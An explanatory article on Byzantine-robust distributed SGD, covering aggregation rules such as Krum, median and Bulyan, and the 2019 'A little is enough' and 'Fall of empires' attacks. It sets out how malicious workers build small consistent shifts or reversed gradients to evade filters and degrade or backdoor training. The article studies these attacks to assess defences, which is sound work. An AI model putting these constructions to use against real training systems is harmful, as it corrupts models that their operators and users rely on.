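# Small consistent biases in distributed SGD: "A little is enough", "Fall of empires" and the defences that use past gradients

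## Distributed training with untrusted workers, and filtering one round at a time (2017–2018)

Distributed training means fitting one machine-learning model with many computers at once. The model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it performs on the training data. Each computer, or worker, uses a share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change, and a central server combines the workers' results. Byzantine-robust learning studies what happens when some workers send wrong results, through malfunction or malice, and how the server can still train a good model. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on computers that fail in arbitrary ways.

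The first defences, from 2017 and 2018, were filters. In each round, the server compared the vectors it received and gave little or no weight to those far from the rest, without using information from earlier rounds. In 2019, two attacks defeated these filters by repeating small biases round after round.

### Averaging, and how one worker can control it

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the server moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. "Stochastic" means that each gradient is an estimate from a random sample of the data. In the synchronous version, training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters x(t) to all n workers, each honest worker draws a sample and returns the gradient it finds there, and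 the server waits for all n vectors v₁, …, vₙ before it updates the model:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Here γ is the step size and F is the aggregation rule, the server's formula for turning n vectors into one. In ordinary training, F is the average.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays, skewed local data and attacks among the reasons a worker can go wrong. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, have federated learning in mind, where the workers are ordinary users' phones and an outsider can reprogram them.

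Averaging gives no protection against a malicious worker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), the preprint by Blanchard and colleagues, proves this in one line. To make the average equal some vector U, the last of n workers sends n·U minus the sum of everyone else's vectors. For example, if nine honest workers each send the number 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The same trick works on any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. The server could set the bad worker's weight to zero only if it could identify that worker. The classical remedy in distributed computing is to have the machines repeat one another's work and compare results, but that would defeat the purpose of sharing the work out.

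### What the attacker controls and knows

In the standard threat model, the attacker controls f of the n workers, with f below n/2. With half or more, the attacker could imitate an honest group as large as the real one, and the server would have no basis for choosing between them. The Byzantine workers can send anything and coordinate. Most early papers also assume they are omniscient, meaning that they see every honest gradient of the round and know the server's rule before choosing their own vectors.

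*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) assumes an omniscient attacker that can read everything but cannot alter the server, impersonate honest workers or delay their messages. Chen and colleagues give the attacker more freedom in one respect, letting it take over a different set of machines in each round. This does not weaken a server that uses only the current round's gradients, because such a server never uses a worker's identity.

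Full knowledge is a worst-case assumption, and an attacker may need much less. If all workers draw from the same data, the Byzantine workers can compute honest gradients on their own samples and use them to estimate what the others are sending. El Mhamdi and colleagues noted this about their own attack, and in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg later built an attack that relies on such estimates.

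Any filter must also tolerate disagreement among the honest workers. Each draws a different sample, so each returns a different gradient. The expected value of these gradients is the true gradient g, but any single one differs from it. The honest spread, σ, is the standard deviation of honest gradients around their mean, measured in one coordinate. If the model has d parameters and the spread is similar in all of them, a typical honest vector is about σ√d from g. Larger samples reduce the spread slowly, since halving σ takes four times as much data per worker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) instead uses σ for the spread of the whole vector.

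### Four rules for a single round

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values received for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest of these values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Unlike with the median, the server needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers to decide how many values to remove.

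The geometric median treats each vector as a point in space and returns the point y with the smallest total distance to all of them:

F = the y that minimises ‖y − v₁‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so remote points affect it less than they affect the ordinary average, which minimises the sum of squared distances. Chen and colleagues divide the workers into batches, average the gradients within each batch, and take the geometric median of the batch averages. More batches tolerate more Byzantine workers but also make the error bound larger.

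Krum, the rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, uses one of the submitted vectors as the update and discards the rest. The server scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 others closest to it, then picks the vector with the lowest score. Krum needs n to be at least 2f + 3.

An example with seven workers and a one-parameter model shows how the rules work. Six are honest, and the seventh sends −50. With n = 7 and f = 1, Krum uses each gradient's four nearest neighbours.

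| Value sent | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 10,343 |

The honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a spread of about 0.24. The plain average of all seven values is −6.3, which has the wrong sign and would push the model uphill. The median and Krum both return 0.9, as does the geometric median, which is the same as the median in one dimension. The trimmed mean drops −50 and 1.4 and returns 0.92, so all of these rules except the plain average handle the outlier.

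They have not removed its influence entirely, though. If the seventh worker had sent +50 instead, the median would have been 1.0 and the trimmed mean 1.06. By choosing between a very high and a very low number, the attacker can move the trimmed mean by 0.14, a little over half the honest spread, even though the filter discards that number.

Krum compares each vector only with its near neighbours to guard against collusion. A simpler rule would choose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. Suppose the example has an eighth worker, also Byzantine, that sends −6.29, the average of the other seven values. The first attacker's value has pulled this average away from the honest values, and the simpler rule selects −6.29 because it is the mean of the whole set. Under Krum, −6.29 scores about 204 because even its nearest honest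 neighbours are far away, and the rule again selects 0.9.

### What the proofs guaranteed

The theorems behind these rules guarantee that the aggregate stays within a bounded distance of the mean of the honest workers' gradients, or of the true gradient, whatever the Byzantine workers send. The bound scales with the spread of the honest workers' gradients.

Chen and colleagues use a lemma about the geometric median. If all but a fraction α < 1/2 of the points lie within a distance r of some centre, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times r of that centre. When all the honest vectors lie within r of the centre, the factor is about 2.7 with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, and 26 with 12 out of 25.

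For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proved that the expected output lies within η·σ√d of the true gradient, where η depends only on n and f. An update helps only if it points broadly the same way as the gradient, and they derived this from the distance bound. If the gradient is longer than η·σ√d, a vector within that distance of it cannot point backwards. For n = 25 and f = 5 their formula gives η ≈ 11, so the guarantee applies only where the gradient is more than about eleven times as long as the typical honest error. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that where the gradient is small relative to the noise, Byzantine workers may use the noise to bias the server's choice. They could guarantee only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019)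 later presented an attack based on the fact that an output can lie within a bounded distance of the true gradient and still point the wrong way.

Yin and colleagues asked a statistician's question instead: how far from the best parameters does training end up? Let b be the number of data points per worker and δ = f/n the Byzantine fraction. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the trimmed mean reaches an error of order

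δ/√b + 1/√(nb)

and no algorithm in their setting can improve on this order. (The median has an extra term of order 1/b, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean.) The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nb data points. The first is the attackers' contribution. Since the honest spread itself shrinks like 1/√b, it amounts to the Byzantine fraction times the honest spread, and adding more workers does not reduce it as long as the fraction stays the same.

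These rates leave out the number of parameters, a serious omission for neural networks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption, which requires only that the gradients have limited variance in every direction. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean then have an error √d times the best achievable one, where d is the number of parameters, so the error is a thousand times larger for a model with a million parameters.

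The bounded-distance guarantee is still the standard one, in a tidier form. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible value of

(squared distance from the aggregate to the honest mean) ÷ (mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their own mean)

over all inputs and all choices of which n − f workers are honest. No rule can bring this below f/(n − 2f), and a small example shows why. Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers who sent 0 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, and a rule with any finite coefficient must return 0. But the honest group might just as well consist of the f workers who sent 1 together with n − 2f of those who sent 0. The mean of that group is f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The answer 0 misses the mean by f/(n − f), and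 squaring this and dividing by the variance gives f/(n − 2f). The server cannot tell a Byzantine minority from honest workers who happened to draw unusual data.

For 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 the floor is 1/3, so in the worst case even the best possible rule misses the honest mean by 0.58 times the honest spread, now measured over the whole vector. Krum does worse. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) showed that the coefficient of a slightly adapted Krum is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), and Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened this bound a little and added a lower one. With the same 25 workers, Krum's worst miss is between 1.2 and 2.8 honest spreads. For MultiKrum, which averages the vectors with the lowest scores (here the best 20), the range is 1.2 to 2.1. Both rules are still used. Bareilles and colleagues cite several recent papers that use one or the other, with practitioners preferring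 MultiKrum.

An error of one or two times the spread of the honest gradients looked harmless in 2018, because SGD copes well with noise of that size, and a little random noise can even help it leave poor solutions. A year later, Baruch and colleagues wrote that all existing attacks and defences assumed that doing damage requires a large change to at least one parameter. This slightly overstated the case, since Yin and colleagues had already warned that Byzantine messages with moderate values are hard to detect and can still do harm. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by swapping the labels on 5% of 40 workers (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on) and letting those workers compute gradients as usual. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained by plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median brought it back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.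 But workers with swapped labels don't try to hide among the honest ones, so the test did not measure how well the filters would work against workers that did.

### A large change in one coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues found an attack that still relied on a large change, as the prevailing view assumed, but one that distance-based rules could not detect. Two honest vectors typically differ by about σ in each coordinate, so over d coordinates the distance between them is of order σ√d. A vector that matches the honest mean except in one coordinate, where it is off by σ√d, lies at a similar distance. Krum and the geometric median use only distances, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. In a network with a million parameters, the attacker can shift one of them by roughly a thousand times its honest spread.

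The attacker waits for the honest gradients, computes their mean, and estimates the most it can add to one coordinate while the server's rule would still select the result. It adds that amount, and all f Byzantine workers send the resulting vector. Sending identical vectors also helps against Krum, because the distance between them is zero, which lowers their scores.

In the MNIST test, 27 of 57 workers were Byzantine and attacked only for the first 50 steps. Under Krum, and under a version of the geometric median restricted to the submitted vectors, the model stayed useless for at least 950 more steps, even though every worker was honest by then. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 18 of 39 workers attacked throughout. Krum lost a third of its accuracy and the geometric median produced no usable model. Training still settled where the loss was nearly flat, as the convergence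 proofs guarantee, but a neural network's loss surface has many flat regions and some of them correspond to bad models.

One rule kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10. It searches through every group of n − f vectors, finds the most tightly packed one, and averages it. The experiment used only 11 workers because the search becomes impractical with many more. With 57 workers, 27 of them attackers, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, and a server checking a billion per second would need more than five months for a single update.

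Their practical answer was Bulyan, which puts a coordinate-wise step after a distance-based one:

1. Run Krum (or another robust rule) on the received vectors, move the winner to a selection set, and repeat on the remainder until the set holds n − 2f vectors.
2. For each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

The first step removes vectors that are far away overall, and the second catches those that are close overall but extreme in one coordinate. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of the workers, while Krum tolerates nearly half. It also discards a lot of what honest workers send. With 39 workers and f = 9, each coordinate of the update is the average of only three values, which is probably why Bulyan learned more slowly than plain averaging when nobody attacked and the samples were small. Under the one-coordinate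 attack, with 9 of 39 workers Byzantine, Bulyan was as accurate on both datasets as averaging only the honest gradients. On MNIST, Krum and the geometric median failed at the higher of two step sizes. At the lower one they withstood the attack but learned very slowly.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also proved that each coordinate of Bulyan's output stays, on average, within a distance on the order of σ from the honest workers' values, where σ is the spread of those values. This reduced the error an attacker could cause in a single coordinate from about σ√d to about σ. An attacker could still cause an error of about σ in all d coordinates at once, in every round, and Baruch and colleagues later exploited this.

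## "A little is enough": a shift hidden in the spread of honest gradients (2019)

Baruch and colleagues published their attack in February 2019, and later papers call it ALIE, after the title. The attacker does not need to see the honest gradients or know which filter the server runs.

### How the attacker builds its vector

Each Byzantine worker starts by computing an honest gradient on its own data. The attacker collects these f gradients and calculates, for every coordinate j, their mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. All the Byzantine workers then send the same vector, whose j-th entry is

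μⱼ + z · σⱼ

The number z sets the size of the shift in units of the honest spread. (In the preprint, workers return updated parameters instead of gradients, but the shift works the same way.)

These estimates can be rough. With 12 Byzantine workers, the estimated mean is typically off by σ/√12, or 0.29σ, and the estimated σ by about a fifth. These errors change at random from round to round, while the shift keeps the same sign. Baruch and colleagues kept z at or below 1.5 in their experiments to allow for these errors.

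ALIE adds zσ to every coordinate, whether the true gradient there is positive or negative, and does not aim at any particular wrong model. The harm is greatest where the true gradient is small compared with σ, because the shift can then outweigh it and reverse the sign of the submitted value. Sampling noise of the same size does much less damage because averaging 51 honest gradients shrinks it to about 0.14σ, while a shift that many workers share does not shrink when averaged.

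### Capturing the median

A minority cannot set the median alone. It needs some honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than its own. The number it needs is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. If s honest values lie above the attackers' value, then more than half of all values are at or above it, and the median lands on the attackers' value.

For example, suppose five attackers join the six honest workers from the previous section, whose values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.24. With n = 11 and f = 5, the attackers need one honest value above theirs to set the median. If they all send 1.23, which is 0.97 spreads above the mean, the honest 1.4 is above them and the other five honest values are below, so the median of the eleven values is 1.23.

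To choose z in advance, the attacker assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the share of such a distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The preprint takes the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, s is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

This fraction should be a share of the n − f honest workers, because only their values can fall beyond the attackers' value. The later version of the paper corrects it to (n − f − s)/(n − f), which is 24/26 or 0.92 in the same example and lowers z to 1.43. The attacker can expect two of the 26 honest workers to fall further out at 1.43σ, but only one at 1.75σ.

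Even when an average of two honest workers lie beyond the attackers, the number varies between coordinates. At z = 1.43, at least two lie beyond them in about 60% of coordinates, compared with 28% at z = 1.75. The attacker loses little in the remaining coordinates, because the median then falls on or next to the highest honest values, which are far from the mean.

When the attackers are just short of half the workers, a larger network allows a larger shift. With 99 Byzantine workers out of 200, the attackers still need only two honest workers, but there are now 101, so the corrected z rises to 2.06.

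### Why Krum selects the attacker

Krum picks the vector with the closest neighbours. It can pick a vector that is off in every coordinate because the honest vectors are also far from the mean, each typically by about σ√d. If the honest workers' errors are independent, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2σ²d, because both vectors' errors contribute.

The attackers' vector is an average plus a deliberate shift, so it has little random error. Its squared distance to an honest vector is about (1 + z²)σ²d. For z below 1, this is less than 2σ²d, the approximate squared distance between two honest vectors. Krum would therefore select the shifted vector even if only one worker sent it, as Baruch and colleagues point out. The server would then apply the full shift to every parameter, with no honest gradients to dilute it.

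Above z = 1, the attackers depend on sending identical copies to get past Krum. Suppose 10 of 51 workers are Byzantine and z = 1. Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest total. An honest vector scores 39 × 2 = 78, in units of σ²d. A Byzantine vector has nine copies of itself at distance zero, so it scores only 30 × 2 = 60 and is selected.

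The same arithmetic predicts that 12 attackers at z = 1.5 will narrowly lose, with 84.5 against 74, but Krum selected them in the experiment with those settings. Real gradients evidently differ from the simple model of independent errors in a way that favours the attacker here.

Bulyan combines the two kinds of rule, so it has the weaknesses of both. If Krum keeps choosing Byzantine vectors for the selection set, they make up a larger share of that set than of the workers. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the set holds 27 vectors, and up to 12 of them (44%) can be Byzantine. The second stage then takes a median over a set that is nearly half Byzantine.

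### The shifts used in the experiments were larger than the formula allows

The experiments used 51 workers, of which 12 were Byzantine in most tests and about 10 in the main comparison on CIFAR-10. That is far from the 24 out of 50 in the worked example, and the allowed shift is much smaller:

| Setting | Honest workers needed | z, preprint's fraction | z, corrected fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Byzantine of 50 | 2 of 26 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
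| 12 Byzantine of 51 | 14 of 39 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 Byzantine of 51 | 16 of 41 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Bulyan's selection set, 12 Byzantine of 27 | 2 of 15 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.5 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. They noted that Bulyan's second stage partly justifies these values. If all 12 attackers reach the selection set, a shift of 1.0σ is within the corrected limit and 1.5σ is somewhat above it. The trimmed mean has no selection stage, and both values are well outside the range in which the attackers capture the median under that rule.

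Twelve workers out of 51 cannot move the median by more than about 0.4σ, because even if they all sent enormous numbers, the median would be the 26th smallest of the 39 honest values. At 1.0σ or 1.5σ, the attack must therefore affect the trimmed mean in another way. The version in these experiments averages the n − 2f values nearest the median, and a value 1σ out is often close enough to be kept. With normally distributed gradients and ten attackers at 1σ, the rule usually keeps most of the ten and discards honest values on the opposite side of the median. By a rough calculation, this moves its output by 0.4σ to 0.5σ, whereas a plain average of all 51 values would move by only 0.2σ.

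In practice, then, z was a setting to adjust rather than a result of the derivation. *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, also 2019), which presents a defence where workers repeat one another's calculations, describes z as a parameter that Baruch and colleagues tuned empirically.

This also narrows the claim that the attack goes "undetected" to mean that the filters in the comparison removed none, or too few, of the malicious values. A server with other checks could notice something wrong. Twelve workers sending identical vectors would be easy to spot, though small random differences would hide this. It is also unusual for the shift to have the same direction in every parameter. Across a million parameters, independent honest errors would average nearly zero, while the attackers' deviations would average zσ. The server can also measure that its model is inaccurate. Baruch and colleagues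 concede this, and suggest that a real operator would probably respond by blocking groups of workers and watching the effect.

### What the shift did to training

Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift a model can tolerate without the filters. They moved all 51 workers' values by z standard deviations and averaged them as usual. The MNIST model had one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 model was a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters. The table gives the highest test accuracy each model reached during training, in per cent.

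| Shift of all workers | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation halved the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. Accuracy on MNIST fell much less. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. Honest workers soon agree on the direction of the gradient when the problem is easy, but keep disagreeing when it is harder. This makes σ larger on the harder problem, so a shift of the same number of standard deviations moves the gradient further.

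The second set of experiments compared the rules with only a minority of the workers attacking. On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers at 1.5σ, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and then the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, even though a single worker can control it completely. Averaging dilutes the shift. With 24% of the workers at 1.5σ, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ. The first experiment, in which an MNIST model lost seven points at 0.5σ, suggests that it would lose less at 0.36σ.

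The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers at 1σ. The preprint gives these results as "drops" without saying whether they are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. They must be shares, because the model started at 59.6% and could not have lost 66 points under Krum. Converted on that basis, the results are:

| Rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
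| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

These figures agree well with the first experiment. Krum's 20% is almost the same as the 20.9% that the model reached when every worker was shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum chose a Byzantine vector in nearly every round. Bulyan's 29% corresponds to a shift of about 0.5σ, and the trimmed mean's 33% to a slightly smaller one, in line with the estimate of 0.4σ to 0.5σ above.

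Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers (two or three machines) attacked. For the other filters, the damage grew with the number of attackers and was already serious when 10% of the workers attacked.

Plain averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one worker send huge values, which would ruin an average, and use the rest for ALIE. They also adapted the method to plant backdoors, training the model to give certain inputs a label the attacker chooses while keeping each parameter within the same range.

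In the abstract of the final version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Baruch and colleagues make the broader claim that fewer than 25% of the workers can cut accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. For MNIST, this is a much larger drop than in the preprint, where even shifting every worker by 1.5σ lowered accuracy by only 19% of its original value.

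### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published three reviews of the paper by Baruch and colleagues. The first reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether its main message was the tautology that defences fail when their assumptions do not hold. The reviewer is right about the theorems, none of which ALIE refutes. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, Krum's guarantee applies only where the true gradient is at least about 23 times as long as the typical honest error, and a shift of one σ per coordinate is well within the error that the proof allows.

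The experiments, on two standard datasets and two ordinary networks, add evidence that the assumptions can fail badly enough to matter in ordinary training, which nobody had shown before. According to the final abstract, honest gradients vary enough to hide an attack, even on MNIST. The reviewer wanted a fuller analysis of that variance. The preprint gives only indirect evidence, since it reports how accuracy falls as z grows but not how large σ is compared with the gradient at different stages of training.

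The NeurIPS (2019) meta-reviewer took a similar view, calling the attack strong and useful but asking for a clearer threat model, since some of the defences might still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

The second reviewer objected to the claim that all existing defences share the same weakness, because the paper had overlooked *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which uses a different kind of defence. *DRACO* has several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can compare the results. In the simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, where f is the number of attackers, and gives everyone in a group the same data. Honest members of a group return identical vectors, and the server keeps the majority's vector. Even if all the attackers are in the same group, its f + 1 honest workers outvote them.

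ALIE fails against this scheme because it relies on honest workers' gradients differing, as they do when workers draw different samples. Within a group, honest workers send identical gradients, so the server can detect even a tiny shift. Whatever the Byzantine workers send, the server recovers exactly the sum it would have received without an attack, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies.

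Chen and colleagues proved that, to tolerate f attackers, any scheme with exact recovery, including DRACO, must have at least 2f + 1 workers process each data point on average. With 12 attackers that means 25 copies of every calculation, so 50 workers would do the useful work of two. The workers also have to share data, which rules out federated learning on private phones. DRACO is therefore an exception to the claim about "all existing defences", but it is practical only when the server can hand out the data and expects very few attackers.

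*DETOX* tests a cheaper compromise and at the same time answers another of the second reviewer's complaints, that the experiments covered only three models on small datasets. Rajput and colleagues used ResNet-18 and VGG13, two much larger image networks, with 45 workers of which only 5 ran ALIE. They compared each filter alone with a version in which groups of three workers computed the same gradient and took a majority vote before the server applied the filter. If the groups are random, five attackers win the vote in fewer than one group of the fifteen on average. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

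| Model and data | Method | MultiKrum | Bulyan | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Filter alone | 45.2 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | With groups of three | 80.3 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | Filter alone | 17.2 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | With groups of three | 43.0 | 46.8 | 59.5 |

All three filters worked well when the five workers sent reversed gradients, and the median alone then reached 90% on CIFAR-10. The attack therefore caused the low figures, not the models or the filters as such. The gain from grouping is harder to interpret because each worker also processed three times as many images per round, which reduces the spread of honest gradients that ALIE exploits, even without the vote. Still, the attack clearly worked on larger networks too, and it succeeded with just 11% of the workers.

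The same experiment helps answer the third reviewer's question about whether the 12 Byzantine workers in the original tests could see the honest gradients. The algorithm in the preprint takes only the Byzantine workers' own vectors as input, but the description of the experiments leaves this unclear. In the *DETOX* tests, the attackers estimated the mean and spread from their own five gradients and still defeated all three filters. The reviewer also asked how many workers make a "representative portion" for such estimates, and five were enough, at least in that setting.

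## "Fall of empires": turning the aggregate against the true gradient (2019)

ALIE adds its shift without regard to the direction of the true gradient. *Fall of Empires*, which Xie and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2019, describes inner product manipulation (IPM), an attack that pushes the aggregate against the true gradient. Every Byzantine worker sends the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by −ε, where ε is a positive number that the attacker chooses.

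### A bounded distance does not fix the direction

The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨g, a⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if the vectors form an angle of less than 90 degrees and negative if the angle is larger. If the server takes a small step γ against an aggregate a, the loss changes by about

−γ · ⟨g, a⟩

where g is the true gradient. The loss therefore falls when the inner product is positive and rises when it is negative.

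Most of the earlier theorems limit the distance between a and g. If that distance is at most r, then

⟨g, a⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · (‖g‖ − r)

and the right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than r. With r = 1 and a gradient of length 2, the inner product is at least 2. With a gradient of length 0.5 it can be as low as −0.25, and the step then goes uphill. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, but r need not shrink with it.

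Blanchard and colleagues had already used this criterion, defining Byzantine resilience by a positive inner product between the true gradient g and the rule's expected output, but their guarantee for Krum covers only long gradients. With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, the gradient must be at least about 59 times as long as the typical honest error, σ√d. Xie and colleagues built an attack for the shorter gradients that the guarantee doesn't cover.

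"Fall of empires" states that the earlier theorems are correct. Its introduction also says that the attacks work even when the theorems' assumptions hold, which is too strong for Krum. When the assumption about the gradient's length holds, Krum's theorem guarantees a positive expected inner product, so no attack can make it negative.

Their revised definition drops the condition on the gradient's length. A rule F is Byzantine-tolerant if, whatever the Byzantine workers send,

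⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0

where E[F] is the rule's average output over the honest workers' random samples. This is more demanding than the older definition near a minimum, but it has an odd gap. A rule that always returns zero satisfies it, and a server using that rule would never train anything.

Later work mostly went back to limiting distances. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) kept the condition on the gradient's length but applied it only where its length exceeds a chosen threshold. They proved that training then reaches a point where the gradient is about as short as the threshold. The robustness coefficient of Bareilles and colleagues also limits a distance. Both approaches allow that the aggregate may point the wrong way close to a minimum, and are meant to keep that region small.

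### How the median reverses its sign

The median theorem covers the worst case, where the honest workers outnumber the attackers by one. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the median of each coordinate is the 13th smallest value. Suppose the true gradient is positive in some coordinate and all 12 attackers send numbers below every honest value. The median is then the smallest honest value. It excludes every malicious number, but it is the most misleading of the honest values.

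Xie and colleagues give an example with three honest workers and two attackers:

- The honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1.
- The attackers send −4 and −2.
- In order, the five values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1.

The server moves the parameter by the right amount in the wrong direction.

The theorem gives a limit on the gradient's size below which this happens on average. The smallest of n − f honest values lies, in expectation, at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below their mean. If every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than that in absolute value, the attackers can give the expected median the opposite sign to the gradient in every coordinate, which makes their inner product negative. For n = 25 and f = 12, the limit is σ/√12, or about 0.29σ.

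As stated, the theorem is slightly too general. The inequality behind it applies to the spread of the values actually drawn, which is usually much smaller than σ when the noise is very lopsided. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.01 and σ is about 0.1, so the theorem's condition holds, but the median cannot be negative because no honest value is.

For normally distributed noise, however, the limit of 0.29σ is very cautious. The smallest of 13 normal values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack reverses the expected median wherever the gradient is below 1.67σ. Guerraoui and colleagues show that the median is safe if the gradient is longer than √(n − f) typical honest errors, which is 3.6 here. If the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, the attack therefore succeeds when the gradient's length is below 1.67 typical honest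 errors, and the condition guarantees safety above 3.6.

The attack depends heavily on the proportion of attackers. With 12 out of 51, as in most of the ALIE tests, the attackers can move the median by only about 0.4σ, so they can reverse only coordinates where the gradient is smaller than this. Gradients this small are common late in training, but the attackers can move the median much further with 12 out of 25.

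### How Krum selects a small reversed vector

Krum discards vectors that are far from the rest, so extreme values do not work against it. The attackers send −ε times the honest mean with a small ε, which puts their vectors just across zero from that mean.

A one-dimensional example from the paper has six honest workers and three attackers that each send −0.1. The mean of the honest values is 0.217. With n = 9 and f = 3, Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours.

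| Value sent | −0.1 (three times) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 0.0244 | 0.0304 | 0.0436 | 0.1060 | 0.1440 | 0.2160 | 0.4320 |

The three attackers send the same value, so only its distances to 0 and 0.02 add to each attacker's score. Krum selects −0.1, and the server moves uphill. If the attackers had instead sent −2.17, which is −10 times the honest mean, each would have scored about 9.5 and Krum would have returned 0.14. The median of the nine values in the table is 0.02, which has the right sign because three attackers are too few to push it below zero here.

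The Krum theorem turns this example into a general condition. It takes the largest number of attackers that Krum allows, so that n − 2f = 3, and makes two assumptions about the honest gradients. Write μ for their mean. Every honest gradient lies within a distance ‖μ‖ of μ, and any two honest gradients are at least ε‖μ‖ apart. The proof then compares scores:

1. A Byzantine vector has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero. Krum counts f + 1 neighbours, so only two of them are honest, and each is at most (2 + ε)‖μ‖ away. The score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖μ‖².
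2. An honest vector has no neighbour closer than ε‖μ‖, whether honest or Byzantine. Its score is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖μ‖².
3. Krum therefore selects a Byzantine vector whenever n − f > 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2.

The server's update is then −εμ, which on average is −ε times the true gradient.

For ε = 0.1, the condition requires more than 884 honest workers. Krum allows almost as many attackers as honest workers, so the total is at least 1,767. In the experiments, Krum failed at the same ε with only 14 honest workers. The condition is sufficient for the attack to succeed but far from necessary, because the proof assumes that the attackers' honest neighbours are as far away as possible and that the honest workers are as close together as possible.

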